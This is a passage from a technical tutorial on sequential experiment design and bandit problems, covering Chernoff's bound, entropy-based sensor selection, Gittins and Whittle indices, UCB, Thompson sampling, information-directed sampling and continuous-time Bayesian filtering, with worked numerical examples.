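where J is the number of hypotheses and δ the permitted error probability. D₀ is the rate of learning when the correct hypothesis guides the choice of experiments, and D₁ is the slowest rate when a wrong one does. In an example with two experiments, three hypotheses and a permitted error of 10%, the second term is about 3.4 and the first about 300,000. This is an upper bound, so the actual number may be much smaller, but the classical theory leaves out the first term altogether.

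Chernoff's proof also assumed that every experiment distinguishes every pair of hypotheses at least slightly, an assumption that the technician's two tests violate. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, weakened this assumption by adding a first phase that gathers evidence about all pairs. Their policy switches to Chernoff's rule only when one hypothesis is sufficiently probable. They also pointed out that his theorem applies to a fixed number of hypotheses. It doesn't guarantee that the number of observations grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, as it can in an efficient search.

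### Which measure of information?

The *entropy* of a belief is a measure of how spread out it is. For a hidden quantity with finitely many values it is

H(b) = −sum over x of b(x) log₂ b(x)

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a known outcome has none. The expected reduction in entropy from an observation is also called the *mutual information* between the observation and the hidden quantity. It is symmetric, so the agent can instead calculate how much less uncertain the observation would be if the hidden quantity were known, which is often easier.

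For a normal belief, reducing the variance from P to P′ lowers the entropy by ½ log₂(P/P′). The reduction in entropy therefore depends on the ratio of the variances, while the reduction in total variance depends on their difference, so the two criteria can lead to different choices. For example, suppose the sensor reads the earlier quantities, with variances 1 and 4, with noise variances 0.1 and 4 respectively. Reading the first lowers the variance by 0.91 and the entropy by 1.73 bits, while reading the second lowers the variance by 2 but the entropy by only half a bit.

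The ratio doesn't change when the engineer switches from metres to millimetres, but Chernoff did not think this a good enough reason to use such a criterion. With several unknowns, the corresponding criterion is the determinant of the covariance matrix, or generalised variance. Chernoff called its popularity "deplorable" because using it means that mathematical convenience determines which errors matter. In one example, the scientist mainly wants to know the dose to which 5% of subjects respond and cares little about the dose for 50%. Minimising the determinant can then reduce the efficiency of the experiment to 56%.

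Expected variance is the appropriate measure when the loss is the squared error. For other decisions, the agent should calculate the expected loss after the measurement, which gives the value of information as defined for the cost-to-go equation. The machine owner from the earlier inspection example shows how much this can matter. Running a faulty machine costs 3 and replacing it costs 1, so the owner replaces it only if the probability of a fault is above one third. That probability is now 0.1, and the owner can choose between two tests:

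- The sensitive test flags every faulty machine, but also 26% of sound ones.
- The specific test flags only a fifth of faulty machines, but never a sound one.

| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flag | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a fault after a flag | 0.30 | 1 |
| Probability of a fault after no flag | 0 | 0.08 |
| Expected reduction in entropy (bits) | 0.175 | 0.069 |
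| Expected reduction in variance | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| Expected saving | 0 | 0.04 |

The sensitive test provides more than twice as much information in bits, and it also does better on variance. But it saves nothing, because the owner will run the machine whatever the result. The specific test leads to a replacement in 2% of cases, and each replacement saves 2 on average.

The saving from one test can also be misleading if the owner can order another. Suppose the sensitive test costs 0.005 and the specific test 0.03, and their errors are independent. Using only the specific test leaves a net saving of 0.01. If the owner starts with the sensitive test and uses the specific one only after a flag, the gross saving is still 0.04 but the average cost of testing falls to 0.015, so the net saving is 0.025. The first test is useful because it shows when the second is worth ordering. This is one reason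 to measure information by entropy when later decisions are unknown or too complicated to calculate, although facts that no decision will use count equally towards entropy.

### When greedy choice is good enough

A greedy agent repeatedly picks the measurement with the largest immediate gain. This avoids searching through all combinations, and in some cases the result is provably close to the best. The usual condition is *submodularity*, or diminishing returns, which means that adding a sensor to a set never helps more than adding it to one of its subsets. If the gain also never falls when a sensor is added, greedy selection of a fixed number of sensors achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain.

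Entropy reduction has this property if the sensors' errors are independent once all the hidden quantities are known. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding guarantee for a single step of the Kalman filter, where the gain is the reduction in the log determinant of the error covariance. Total variance, which engineers usually want to reduce, does not have the property in general.

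It fails when measurements are useful only in combination. Let θ have variance 1, and let three sensors be available, of which the engineer can use two:

- Sensor 1 reads θ + b, where b is an unknown bias with variance 100.
- Sensor 2 reads b.
- Sensor 3 reads θ with noise variance 9.

Sensors 1 and 2 each have noise variance 0.01. Sensor 1 alone removes about 0.01 of the variance of θ, sensor 2 alone removes nothing, and together they remove 0.98. Sensor 3 alone removes 0.1, so the greedy engineer chooses it first. Adding either remaining sensor then removes less than 0.01 more, so the final reduction is 0.11 instead of 0.98. The greedy result becomes arbitrarily poor by comparison as sensors 1 and 2 become more precise and the bias and sensor 3's noise grow.

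Greedy selection by the joint entropy of θ and b would choose sensors 1 and 2, because learning the bias also reduces this entropy. But it would choose the same sensors if sensor 1 measured only some other irrelevant quantity with a large variance.

*On the Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Sensor Selection and Attack* (2020) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for choosing a Kalman filter's sensors can guarantee a mean squared error within a constant factor of the best possible, even for stable systems and sensors of equal cost. It also gives examples with only three state variables in which greedy selection performs arbitrarily badly.

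These are worst cases, and many actual problems are easier. Chamon, Pappas and Ribeiro (2019), in *Approximate Supermodularity of Kalman Filter Sensor Selection*, measure how far the mean squared error departs from diminishing returns and use this to derive a weaker guarantee. *A Unified Approach to Optimally Solving Sensor Scheduling and Sensor Selection Problems* (2023) computes exact optima for small problems, where greedy selection comes much closer to the optimum than the proved bounds guarantee. An engineer can make the same comparison on a smaller version of a problem before using greedy selection on the full one.

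### When the agent must travel to its measurements

Greedy choice has a further weakness when taking one measurement makes others unavailable. Loxley (2025), in *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration*, studied this in six simulated environments where an agent had to learn how its actions moved it from state to state. Some states were traps the agent could not leave.

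The simplest environment had two states, and one action moved the agent permanently from the first to the second. Moving there took one of the agent's 20 steps. The best plan divided the other 19 almost equally among the three remaining things to learn, as 6, 7 and 6. A greedy agent moved within two steps, so it made at most one of its 19 observations in the first state and the rest in the second.

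To avoid this, Loxley kept the greedy rule but forbade the actions that lead to traps until a certain time. In a maze of 25 squares with three traps, the agent explored for 383 of its 400 steps before entering a trap, and by then its model was good enough to find the shortest way out. However, Loxley chose the forbidden actions and the waiting times by simulating each environment many times. An agent with only one attempt would need another way to choose them.

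In *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that maximised mutual information while pursuing a task. The four simulations involved a vehicle moving in a plane, a damped pendulum, and two chases in which the evader had to learn how its pursuer behaved. In each, the agent updated its estimates after every observation and planned using a weighted sum of task cost and information. Palafox and colleagues varied the weight on information and compared the results with those from random actions and from an agent that gave information no weight.

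In all four simulations, giving more weight to information reduced errors in the estimated parameters and improved predictions of new data. In the last chase, the agent that ignored information still learned more than the one acting at random, perhaps because escaping happened to require informative manoeuvres. The agents' models always had the correct form, with only the parameters unknown, which makes learning easier. The experiments measured success by the accuracy of the models, so they support using mutual information to learn a system but don't establish how much task performance is worth giving up to gain information.

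## Choosing among independent options

Suppose a doctor has several new drugs, and results from one provide no evidence about the others. Each treatment then changes only the doctor's belief about the drug used. This is the standard *multi-armed bandit*. Its filter only has to keep counts, as in the earlier drug trial.

In 1974 Gittins and Jones showed that, under certain conditions, the agent can find the best choice by calculating one number for each option from that option's record alone and choosing the option with the highest number. Without this result, planning looks hard because the best choice could depend on all the beliefs together, and ten drugs with 100 possible records each have 10²⁰ joint records. Here the agent maximises rewards instead of minimising costs, and the discount factor is β instead of α, as is usual in work on bandits.

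### The Gittins index

A shop owner orders stock every week. The usual supplier brings a profit of 0.8 each time. A new supplier is either reliable, with a profit of 1 every time, or unreliable, with no profit. The probability that it is reliable is p, and one order is enough to find out.

The *Gittins index* of an uncertain option is the sure payment per period, λ, that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that payment for ever and trying the option first, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. Taking λ for ever is worth λ/(1 − β). Trying the new supplier is worth 1/(1 − β) if it is reliable. If it is not, the owner gets nothing this week and λ from next week on. The two choices are equal when

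λ/(1 − β) = p/(1 − β) + (1 − p)βλ/(1 − β)

which gives an index of

λ = p / (1 − β(1 − p))

With p = 0.3 and β = 0.9, the index is 0.3/0.37, or 0.81. This exceeds the usual supplier's sure profit of 0.8, so the owner should try the new supplier first, even though the first order has an expected profit of only 0.3. The expected total is 8.04 if the owner tries the new supplier and 8 if the owner stays with the usual one. With β = 0.5, the future matters less and the index falls to 0.46, so the owner should stay with the usual supplier.

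For any option, the index is the largest value, over all rules for when to stop, of

(expected discounted reward until stopping) / (expected discounted number of plays until stopping)

The agent must play at least once, and can use anything it has seen so far to decide when to stop. For the new supplier, the best rule is to stop after a failure. The two expectations are 3 and 3.7, and their ratio is again 0.81.

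Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, lists the indices of drugs with a uniform prior when β is 0.9. An untried drug has an expected recovery rate of 0.5 but an index of 0.70, so the doctor should try it unless another treatment is known to cure more than 70% of patients. A drug with one recovery in three patients has an expected rate of 0.40 and an index of 0.5163. A drug with five recoveries in eleven patients has a higher expected rate, 0.46, but a slightly lower index, 0.5156. The doctor should choose the less tested drug. (Weber's example reads the table's labels as counts of recoveries and failures, when they are those counts plus one, but the preference is the same either way.)

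Calculating these indices takes much less work than solving the joint problem. According to *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, the number of calculations is of order ½(T − 1)(T − 2) if everything after T patients is ignored, or about 280,000 for T = 750. This number does not grow exponentially with the number of drugs.

The index also solves some search problems. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes an agent that can keep only one prize and has already found one worth 10. Two closed boxes remain, and each costs 1 to open. Box 1 contains 14 or nothing, with equal probability. Box 2 contains 18 with probability one fifth, and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose box 1, which would give it 11 on average after the opening cost, compared with 10.6 for box 2. But a closed box's index is the value of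 the prize in hand at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the cost. The index is 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, so the agent should open box 2 first, and then box 1 if box 2 is empty. This earns 11.4 on average after costs, compared with 11.3 in the opposite order.

### Charging a rent

Surprisingly, separate calculations can solve the joint problem. *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives a proof that makes the reason fairly clear. Suppose the agent pays rent each time it uses an option, and the landlord sets the rent at the option's index. By the definition of the index, the agent can then at best break even. If the option does badly, its index falls below the rent and the agent would give it up, so the landlord lowers the rent to the new index. If the index later rises, the landlord leaves the rent unchanged.

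The new supplier starts with a rent of 0.81. If it is reliable, its index rises to 1 but the rent stays at 0.81, so the owner gains 0.19 every week. If it is unreliable, the owner loses 0.81 once and the rent drops to zero. The expected gain, 0.3 × 1.89, and the expected loss, 0.7 × 0.81, are both 0.57.

The proof then takes three steps:

1. Under any policy, the expected total reward is at most the expected total rent, because no option can be expected to make a profit.
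2. The rents of each option never rise. If they run 10, 10, 9, 5 for one option and 20, 15, 7, 4 for another, the agent pays the most discounted rent by taking them in the order 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 4. It does this by always using the option with the highest current rent.
3. An agent that always uses the option with the highest index pays the rents in this order. It also breaks even, since it never leaves an option whose index is above its rent. Its expected reward therefore equals the largest total rent that any policy could pay, and no policy can earn more.

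The second step requires each option's sequence of rents to be the same whatever the agent does with the others, so the options must be independent and must not change while the agent leaves them alone. Discounting must be geometric so that a delay reduces all of an option's later rewards by the same factor and leaves its break-even rent unchanged.

A fixed deadline violates the last condition. If the shop will close after N more weeks and every week counts equally, the index of the new supplier is pN / (1 + p(N − 1)). With p = 0.3, this is 0.81 when ten weeks remain, 0.68 when five remain and 0.3 in the last week. The index falls even if the owner never orders from that supplier, so choosing the supplier with the highest index is no longer always optimal.

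Some of the other assumptions can be relaxed. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) replaces full independence of the options' information with conditional independence. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) extends the theorem to an agent that has a set of possible models instead of a single prior.

### When options are related

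Suppose the shop owner can also order through a broker. These orders bring a profit of only 0.75, but the broker's records show whether the new supplier is reliable. Judged by its own payments, the broker has an index of 0.75, the lowest of the three. Yet the best plan is to use the broker for one week and then switch to whichever supplier is better:

0.75 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8) = 8.49

Trying the new supplier directly gives 8.04. The index misses the difference because it values only what an option reveals about itself.

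Scully and Terenin mention another exception, in which the agent may take the contents of a closed box without first paying to look inside. They argue that the index can still be a good guide when it is not optimal. One example is searching for the best setting of an expensive process, where testing one setting also gives information about similar ones.

### Options that change while the agent ignores them

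Other problems fail the second condition. A radio channel can become busy while the decision-maker is not using it, and a moving target becomes harder to locate while the radar points elsewhere. Such options are called *restless*. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews the large literature on them. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard in general, even when the options change deterministically.

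Peter Whittle proposed an index for restless options in the 1980s. Suppose the agent may use M of its N options at each step. Whittle relaxed this limit to hold only on average, and enforced it by adding a reward λ for each option left unused. The problem then splits into one problem per option. The *Whittle index* of an option in its current state is the value of λ at which using it and leaving it unused are equally good. The agent uses the M options with the highest indices. If options do not change while unused, the Whittle index is the same as the Gittins index.

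One case simple enough to solve by hand has a single sensor that tracks two drifting quantities to keep their total variance low. A reading is exact, so it reduces the variance of the quantity being read to zero. Without a reading, the first quantity's variance rises by 1 per step and the second's by 4.5.

Consider one quantity alone, with drift q and a charge of λ per reading (a charge for use has the same effect as a payment for non-use). Reading it at every nth step costs, on average,

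q(n − 1)/2 + λ/n

per step. Waiting one step longer between readings costs the same when λ = qn(n + 1)/2, so this is the Whittle index n steps after the last reading. For the first quantity it runs 1, 3, 6, 10, and for the second 4.5, 13.5. The sensor should therefore read the second quantity twice and then the first, when the indices are 4.5 and 6, and repeat. The total variance then averages 2.5. An agent that always read the quantity with the larger variance would read the first only at every fifth step, for an average of 2.9.

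The index makes sense only if an agent that leaves an option alone in a given state would still do so at any higher payment λ. Whittle called this *indexability* and knew of no simple test for it. It holds in the sensor example because a higher charge always means longer waits. Niño-Mora reports that Dance and Silander solved a long-standing open problem by proving it for noisy readings of a single quantity tracked by a Kalman filter.

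Even with indexability, Whittle's rule is only approximate. Whittle conjectured that its average reward per option would approach the optimum as M and N grew in a fixed ratio. In 1990, Weber and Weiss found a counterexample and proved the conjecture under an extra condition. When N is large, the proportions of options in each state approximately follow a differential equation, and the condition is that every solution of this equation converges to the same point. *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* (2022) notes that most applications of the index come without a proof that it is asymptotically optimal in their setting.

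Newer methods avoid the condition by optimising the large-N approximation directly. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) describes them as harder to compute than the Whittle index but asymptotically optimal in general. *Achieving an $O(1/N)$ Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) reduces the shortfall to order 1/N for a broad class of problems that includes restless bandits. Whittle's index therefore now has practical alternatives for large systems, though it is still among the easiest to compute.

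### The least possible regret

The Gittins index gives the best average result for an agent with a particular prior and discount factor. Another approach, which *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) prefers for most purposes, is to treat the options as unknown but fixed distributions and evaluate how well a policy performs whatever those distributions are. The usual measure is *regret*, the accumulated loss compared with an agent that knew the best option from the start.

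Robbins had shown in 1952 that the average loss per play can fall to zero. In 1985 Lai and Robbins found how slowly the total must still grow. Their lower bound covers every policy whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, the number of plays, whatever the true success rates. (This excludes policies such as "always choose option 2", which have no regret when they happen to be right.) For large T, the expected regret is at least about

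log T × sum over inferior options i of (θ* − θᵢ) / D(θᵢ, θ*)

where θ* is the best success rate and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the results of one play at the two rates. For rates of 0.5 and 0.6,

D = 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204

and the bound is (0.1/0.0204) log T, or about 4.9 log T. Over 10,000 plays that is a loss of 45 successes, from about 450 plays of the worse option.

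The reasoning resembles Chernoff's. The agent should not abandon an option while the probability that it is the best one is much above 1/T, because the loss from a mistake could continue for T plays. It takes about (log T)/D plays of the worse option to reduce the probability that its rate is really 0.6 to about 1/T.

The bound describes only the long run. For T = 100 the formula gives a loss of 23, but an agent that chose the wrong option every time would lose only 10. With rates this close together, the formula can't be accurate until T is at least about 300.

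### Upper confidence bounds

One way to achieve regret of order log T is to choose the option that could most plausibly turn out to be very good. At each round, an *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) rule has two steps:

1. For every option, calculate the highest average reward that is still plausible given the data.
2. Choose the option for which this figure is highest, and record the result.

A common version, UCB1, tries every option once and then calculates

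average reward so far + √(2 log t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has chosen that option. After 1,000 rounds, the added term is 0.37 for an option with 100 plays and 0.12 for one with 900. An option that the agent neglects slowly becomes more attractive, because log t keeps rising while n does not.

UCB1 needs no prior but assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its expected regret is at most a constant plus the sum, over the inferior options, of 8 log T divided by the gap between that option's mean reward and the best option's. For two options with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the logarithmic term is 80 log T, about sixteen times the Lai–Robbins lower bound. More refined versions of UCB1 come much closer to that bound.

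*Bayes-UCB* instead uses the filter, taking a high quantile of the current belief about each option's average reward and raising the quantile as t grows. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2020) gives the quantile as 1 − 1/(t(log T)ᶜ). They report that Kaufmann and colleagues proved regret of the optimal order for success-or-failure rewards when c is at least 5, although c = 0 usually did best in simulations. The prior affects the bonus in early rounds, but the guarantee does not require the true rates to have been drawn from it.

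The Gittins index has a similar form. For a normal belief and a fixed horizon, *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) writes it as m + √(2P log B), where B is at least 1 and depends on the belief and the number of rounds left. The square-root term shrinks as the deadline approaches, unlike the bonus in UCB1.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson's 1933 proposal now usually takes this form:

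1. Draw one possible value for each option's average reward from the current belief.
2. Choose the option with the highest drawn value.
3. Observe the result, update the belief and draw again.

The agent therefore chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. In the shop example without the broker, the owner would order from the new supplier with probability 0.3 each week until the first such order showed whether that supplier was reliable.

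The guarantees for Thompson sampling depend on what one assumes about the prior. For success-or-failure rewards, suitable versions reach the Lai–Robbins bound whatever the true rates. Other results average over the prior and so assume that it is correct. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give one such limit. If rewards vary by at most 1, the expected regret is at most

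√(½ K H T)

where K is the number of options and H is the entropy, in natural units, of the agent's initial belief about which option is best. With two options that are equally likely to be best, this is 83 after 10,000 rounds. A prior that already favours one option makes H smaller.

These results compare the agent with someone who knows the best option. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, with the best that any learner could do. It proves that Thompson sampling makes, in expectation, at most twice as many mistakes as any other policy, where a mistake is any round in which the agent does not choose the best option. This confirms a 2014 conjecture previously proved only for two options. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found the new proof.

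The last round of a problem shows where the factor of two comes from. If one option is best with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, choosing the first is wrong 10% of the time. Thompson sampling is wrong with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. As the first option's probability of being best approaches 1, the ratio of these error rates approaches 2.

The theorem holds for any horizon and for geometric discounting, but like the Gittins theorem it requires independent options that do not change while unused. The proof exchanges unused options between two imaginary copies of the world, and independence ensures that this does not change any probabilities. The prior must also be correct. Because the theorem concerns the number of mistakes, not their size, it does not imply that Thompson sampling has at most twice the regret of the best policy.

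*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies what happens when an agent chooses between two options and none of its models is true. In one case, using either option produces data that seem to favour that option, so the belief can settle on the worse one, and regret then accumulates indefinitely. In another, using either option produces data that count against it, so the belief never settles.

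### Information that does not pay

A weakness of both UCB and Thompson sampling is that they choose only options that might be the best, so they never use the broker, who is always worse than the usual supplier.

Ignoring what one option reveals about the others can cause a large loss. Russo and Van Roy describe a problem in which one of K options gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An extra option never gives more than one half, but its reward identifies the good option. With K = 100, UCB and Thompson sampling never choose the extra option and try the others one by one, losing about 50 on average, while choosing the extra option once would identify the good one at a loss of less than 1.

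Their alternative, *information-directed sampling*, compares the cost of each choice with how much it would reveal about which option is best. Let Δ be the expected regret of the next choice, and let g be the expected reduction in entropy about the identity of the best option. The agent chooses so as to minimise

Δ² / g

The agent may choose at random, in which case Δ and g are averages over the possible choices. Russo and Van Roy prove that the agent never needs to mix more than two options. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) uses this result in a method that finds the best mixing probability for every pair of options, then uses the pair with the lowest ratio.

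In the shop, knowing which supplier was better would give an expected profit of 0.86 a week. The three choices compare as follows:

| Option | Expected profit now | Regret, Δ | Information, g (bits) | Δ²/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Usual supplier | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0 | infinite |
| Broker | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.014 |

No mixture improves on the broker alone, so the owner uses the broker for one week and then knows which supplier to keep. The total expected regret is 0.11. Under a UCB rule that treats a profit of 1 as plausible, the owner would start with the new supplier, and the regret would be 0.56. Thompson sampling would raise it to 0.70, because the owner would also spend an average of 2.3 weeks with the usual supplier before trying the new one.

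The square in the ratio comes from the proof of the regret bound. If Δ²/g is at most Ψ in every round, the regret in each round is at most √(Ψg). The total information gained cannot exceed the initial entropy H, and for a given total, the sum of the square roots is largest when the information is spread evenly over the T rounds, so the total regret is at most √(ΨHT). For information-directed sampling, Ψ is at most K/2, which gives the same bound as for Thompson sampling. If every option reveals the same data, Ψ is at most ½, however many options there are.

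A rule that counts only information about which option is best avoids some of the waste described for entropy and sensors, since facts that could not change the choice have no value. But the rule does not account for the deadline. In the shop's last week, it would still select the broker, even though the usual supplier would earn more and the shop would have no later week in which to use the information.

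Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, adapt the rule to discounted rewards and add a parameter that moves it between pure exploitation and a strong preference for information. They test it on two coins with only two possible sets of biases, a problem small enough to solve exactly. When the two coins are equally informative, total regret stays bounded however long the agent plays. When one coin is known to be fair, so tossing it reveals nothing, regret grows logarithmically with the number of tosses, in agreement with the classical lower bounds.

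### Deriving the bonus from the filter

A UCB rule adds a bonus for uncertainty, but this is useful only if a choice can reduce the uncertainty. In a simple example from Cohen and Treetanthiploet, one option has an unknown average reward and another always gives a reward of 1. The agent sees what reward the first option would have given in every round, whether or not it chose that option, so it should compare its current estimate m of the average reward with 1 and add no bonus.

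Their method, *asymptotic randomised control*, calculates the bonus from the way the filter would move after each choice. The main obstacle is that the value of the best option is a maximum. As a function of the estimates, a maximum has a sharp corner where two options are equal, and an expansion in derivatives does not work there. They replace it with the smooth function

λ log(sum over i of exp(mᵢ/λ))

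which approaches the maximum as λ approaches zero. They then expand the expected future reward to second order in the changes that one observation makes to the means and variances. If rewards are normal and the beliefs about the options are independent, the bonus for choosing option i is

[β/(1 − β)] × [1/(2λ)] × sum over j of wⱼ(1 − wⱼ)Rᵢⱼ

The first factor is the weight given to the future. Rᵢⱼ is how much choosing i would reduce the variance of the belief about j. The Kalman formula gives this reduction as P²/(P + σ²). The weights wⱼ are proportional to exp(mⱼ/λ), so wⱼ(1 − wⱼ) is close to zero when j is clearly the best option or clearly not, because information about j would not change the decision in either case. In the example where the agent always sees the first option's reward, both choices have the same bonus, so the bonus does not affect which one the agent chooses.

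At each round, the agent:

1. adds the bonus to each option's expected reward;
2. chooses an option at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(total/λ);
3. observes the result, runs the filter, and reduces λ in proportion to the remaining variance.

Suppose m = 0.9, the noise variance is 1, β = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, and the agent now sees the first option's reward only when it chooses that option. If P is 0.05, the bonus is 0.23 and the agent chooses the first option with probability 0.79. If P is 0.01, the bonus is only 0.01 and the probability is 0.29, close to the 0.27 it would be with no bonus.

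The approximation is meant for small variances. Cohen and Treetanthiploet prove that its loss compared with the optimal policy is at most proportional to the variance. For an agent that chooses once, from the initial estimates, their bound is proportional to the standard deviation, which is much larger than the variance when both are small. The constants are unspecified, so the bounds do not determine how small the variance must be before the method is better.

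Another 1,000 simulations covered 2,000 rounds each, with 50 options. In one setting, the first option's reward was 1 less than its own unknown mean, but choosing it revealed a noisy reward for every option. The new method did about as well there as information-directed sampling, with much less computation, and far better than the other rules. In a setting with overlapping rewards, information-directed sampling needed too much computation to run.

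In the simulations, an agent that has identified some options as poor rarely tries them again, so their variances stay large. λ therefore stays large too, and the agent keeps choosing at random among the few best options even when it has correctly identified the best one. As a result, its regret rises slowly but steadily. Choosing the option with the highest total, without randomising, removed this problem in the simulations, but Cohen and Treetanthiploet do not prove a regret bound for either version.

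## Solving problems in continuous time

So far the agent has alternated between acting and observing. A motor controller may instead adjust its voltage continuously while receiving an unbroken stream of readings. Some formulas become simpler in this setting, but it is harder to specify which policies are permitted.

### Noise and the observation record

The usual model of continuous noise is *Brownian motion*, W, a path that wanders at random without jumps. Its change over a period of length Δ is normal with mean zero and variance Δ, and is independent of everything earlier. The motor of unknown strength becomes

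dy = θu dt + σ dW

where dy is the change in the shaft's position over a very short time dt, and σ sets the size of the noise.

Over short periods the noise hides the motor's effect. If θu and σ are both 1, the motor moves the shaft by 0.01 in a time of 0.01, while the noise typically moves it by 0.1. But the squares of the noise add up predictably. Each change over 0.01 has an average square of 0.01, so a hundred of them total about 1, and the total gets closer to 1 as the periods get shorter. This is the basis of the rule (dW)² = dt, which adds second-derivative terms to the ordinary rules of calculus. It also lets the agent determine σ from the record almost at once. An unknown that affected the noise would therefore be a very different problem, as Cohen and colleagues remark, and they let θ affect only the *drift*, the part of the equation multiplied by dt.

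A *filtration* describes the observation history mathematically. For each time t, it contains every yes-or-no question that can be answered from the record up to t, such as "has the shaft ever been past 2?" This collection can only grow with t. A policy that uses only the record must base its action at t on the answers available by then. With the same θ and the same noise, turning the motor on changes the record, so the filtration depends on the control.

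### Two equations for the belief

Let the drift be any function h(u, θ), and set σ to 1. For a function φ of the unknown, write π(φ) for its expected value under the current belief. Taking φ(θ) = θ gives the mean, and taking φ = 1 for θ below one half and 0 otherwise gives the probability that θ is below one half. The *Kushner–Stratonovich equation*, in the form used by Cox, Källblad and Wang (2025), in *A Measure-Valued HJB Perspective on Bayesian Optimal Adaptive Control*, is

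dπ(φ) = [π(φh) − π(φ)π(h)] (dy − π(h) dt)

The square bracket is the covariance between φ and the drift under the current belief. The second factor is the innovation, the actual movement minus the expected one. For the motor, h = uθ and the equation for the mean is

dm = uP (dy − mu dt)

This is the discrete-time update over a very short step. The term Pu² in the denominator of the old weight disappears because the noise is much larger than the signal. If the hidden quantity also moves, the equation gains a prediction term, the expected rate at which the dynamics change φ.

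The innovation equals (h − π(h)) dt + dW. Someone who knew θ would usually see a drift in it, but to the agent it is pure Brownian noise, because π(h) already contains any drift the agent could predict. The agent never sees W, but it can compute the innovation and use it in place of W in every equation.

Péron, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *A Continuous Time Formulation of Stochastic Dual Control*, worked out the case in which θ is +1 or −1. If p is the probability of +1, then

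dp = 2p(1 − p)u × innovation

When θ is +1, p rises at an average rate of 4p(1 − p)²u². With u = 1, this rate is 0.5 per unit of time at p = 0.5 and 0.036 at p = 0.9. Doubling the voltage u quadruples the rate.

The product π(φ)π(h) makes the Kushner–Stratonovich equation nonlinear. The *Zakai equation* avoids this by using weights that need not add up to one. If Z(φ) is the weighted total of φ, then

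dZ(φ) = Z(φh) dy

and dividing Z(φ) by the total weight Z(1) gives π(φ). The raw movement dy drives this equation instead of the innovation. With two possible signs, the weights z₊ and z₋ follow

dz₊ = u z₊ dy and dz₋ = −u z₋ dy

so when a positive voltage moves the shaft to the right, the first weight grows and the second shrinks. Each weight can be updated without knowing the other.

### A circular definition

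A permitted action depends on the record so far, but the record solves the equation for y, which contains the action. This circularity causes no problem when agent and system take turns, because each action is fixed before the next observation arrives. In continuous time there is no next observation, so the existence of a solution needs proof. Even when a solution exists, the record can contain randomness that was not in the noise, as in an example due to Tsirel'son with a bounded drift that depends on the past path.

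In the *strong formulation*, θ and the noise path W are given at the start, and the control determines the record. Cohen and colleagues first allow controls that depend on anything, including θ and W, which guarantees that every control has a record. They then keep only the controls whose actions can be worked out from the record they produce. This set is awkward to use because the sum of two permitted controls may not be permitted. Dynamic programming also depends on switching from one control to another partway through, and such a switch may not be permitted because the second control may rely on information missing from the first one's record.

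The *weak formulation* treats the noise as part of the choice. In its most common version, the set of possible records stays fixed and the control changes their probabilities. Imagine a thousand recorded paths of pure Brownian noise, all equally likely. If θ = 1, a control that pushes to the right gives more weight to the paths that happen to drift right. With σ = 1, the weight of each path is the likelihood ratio

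exp(∫ θu dy − ½ ∫ θ²u² dt)

Averaging this ratio over the prior gives the total weight Z(1) in the Zakai equation. Because the records never change, the filtration no longer depends on the control, which removes the circularity.

It seems reasonable to let the noise W vary, because the agent cannot observe it and expected cost depends only on probabilities. Extra independent randomness also reveals nothing about θ. On the other hand, the noise arises regardless of what the agent does, and a weak formulation may let the agent act on more than the record. Cohen and colleagues also object to a condition in some earlier work that the "observation" filtration be independent of θ, since the point of observing is to learn about θ.

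### When no best control exists

In 1991 Beneš, Karatzas and Rishel found a problem in which these distinctions matter. The drift is θu, and the loss at each moment is y², discounted over an infinite horizon. They proved that no optimal control exists among *strict-sense* controls, which use only the observation record, although one does exist among *wide-sense* controls, which may use a somewhat larger filtration.

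A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let θ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let u lie between −1 and 1, and let effort be free. The shaft starts at 10, far to the right of its target. The evidence so far is v = ∫ u dy, which is positive when the data favour θ = +1. The natural rule is to push at full strength in whichever direction will probably bring the shaft back:

u = −1 when v is positive, u = +1 when v is negative

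This rule also learns as fast as the limit on u allows.

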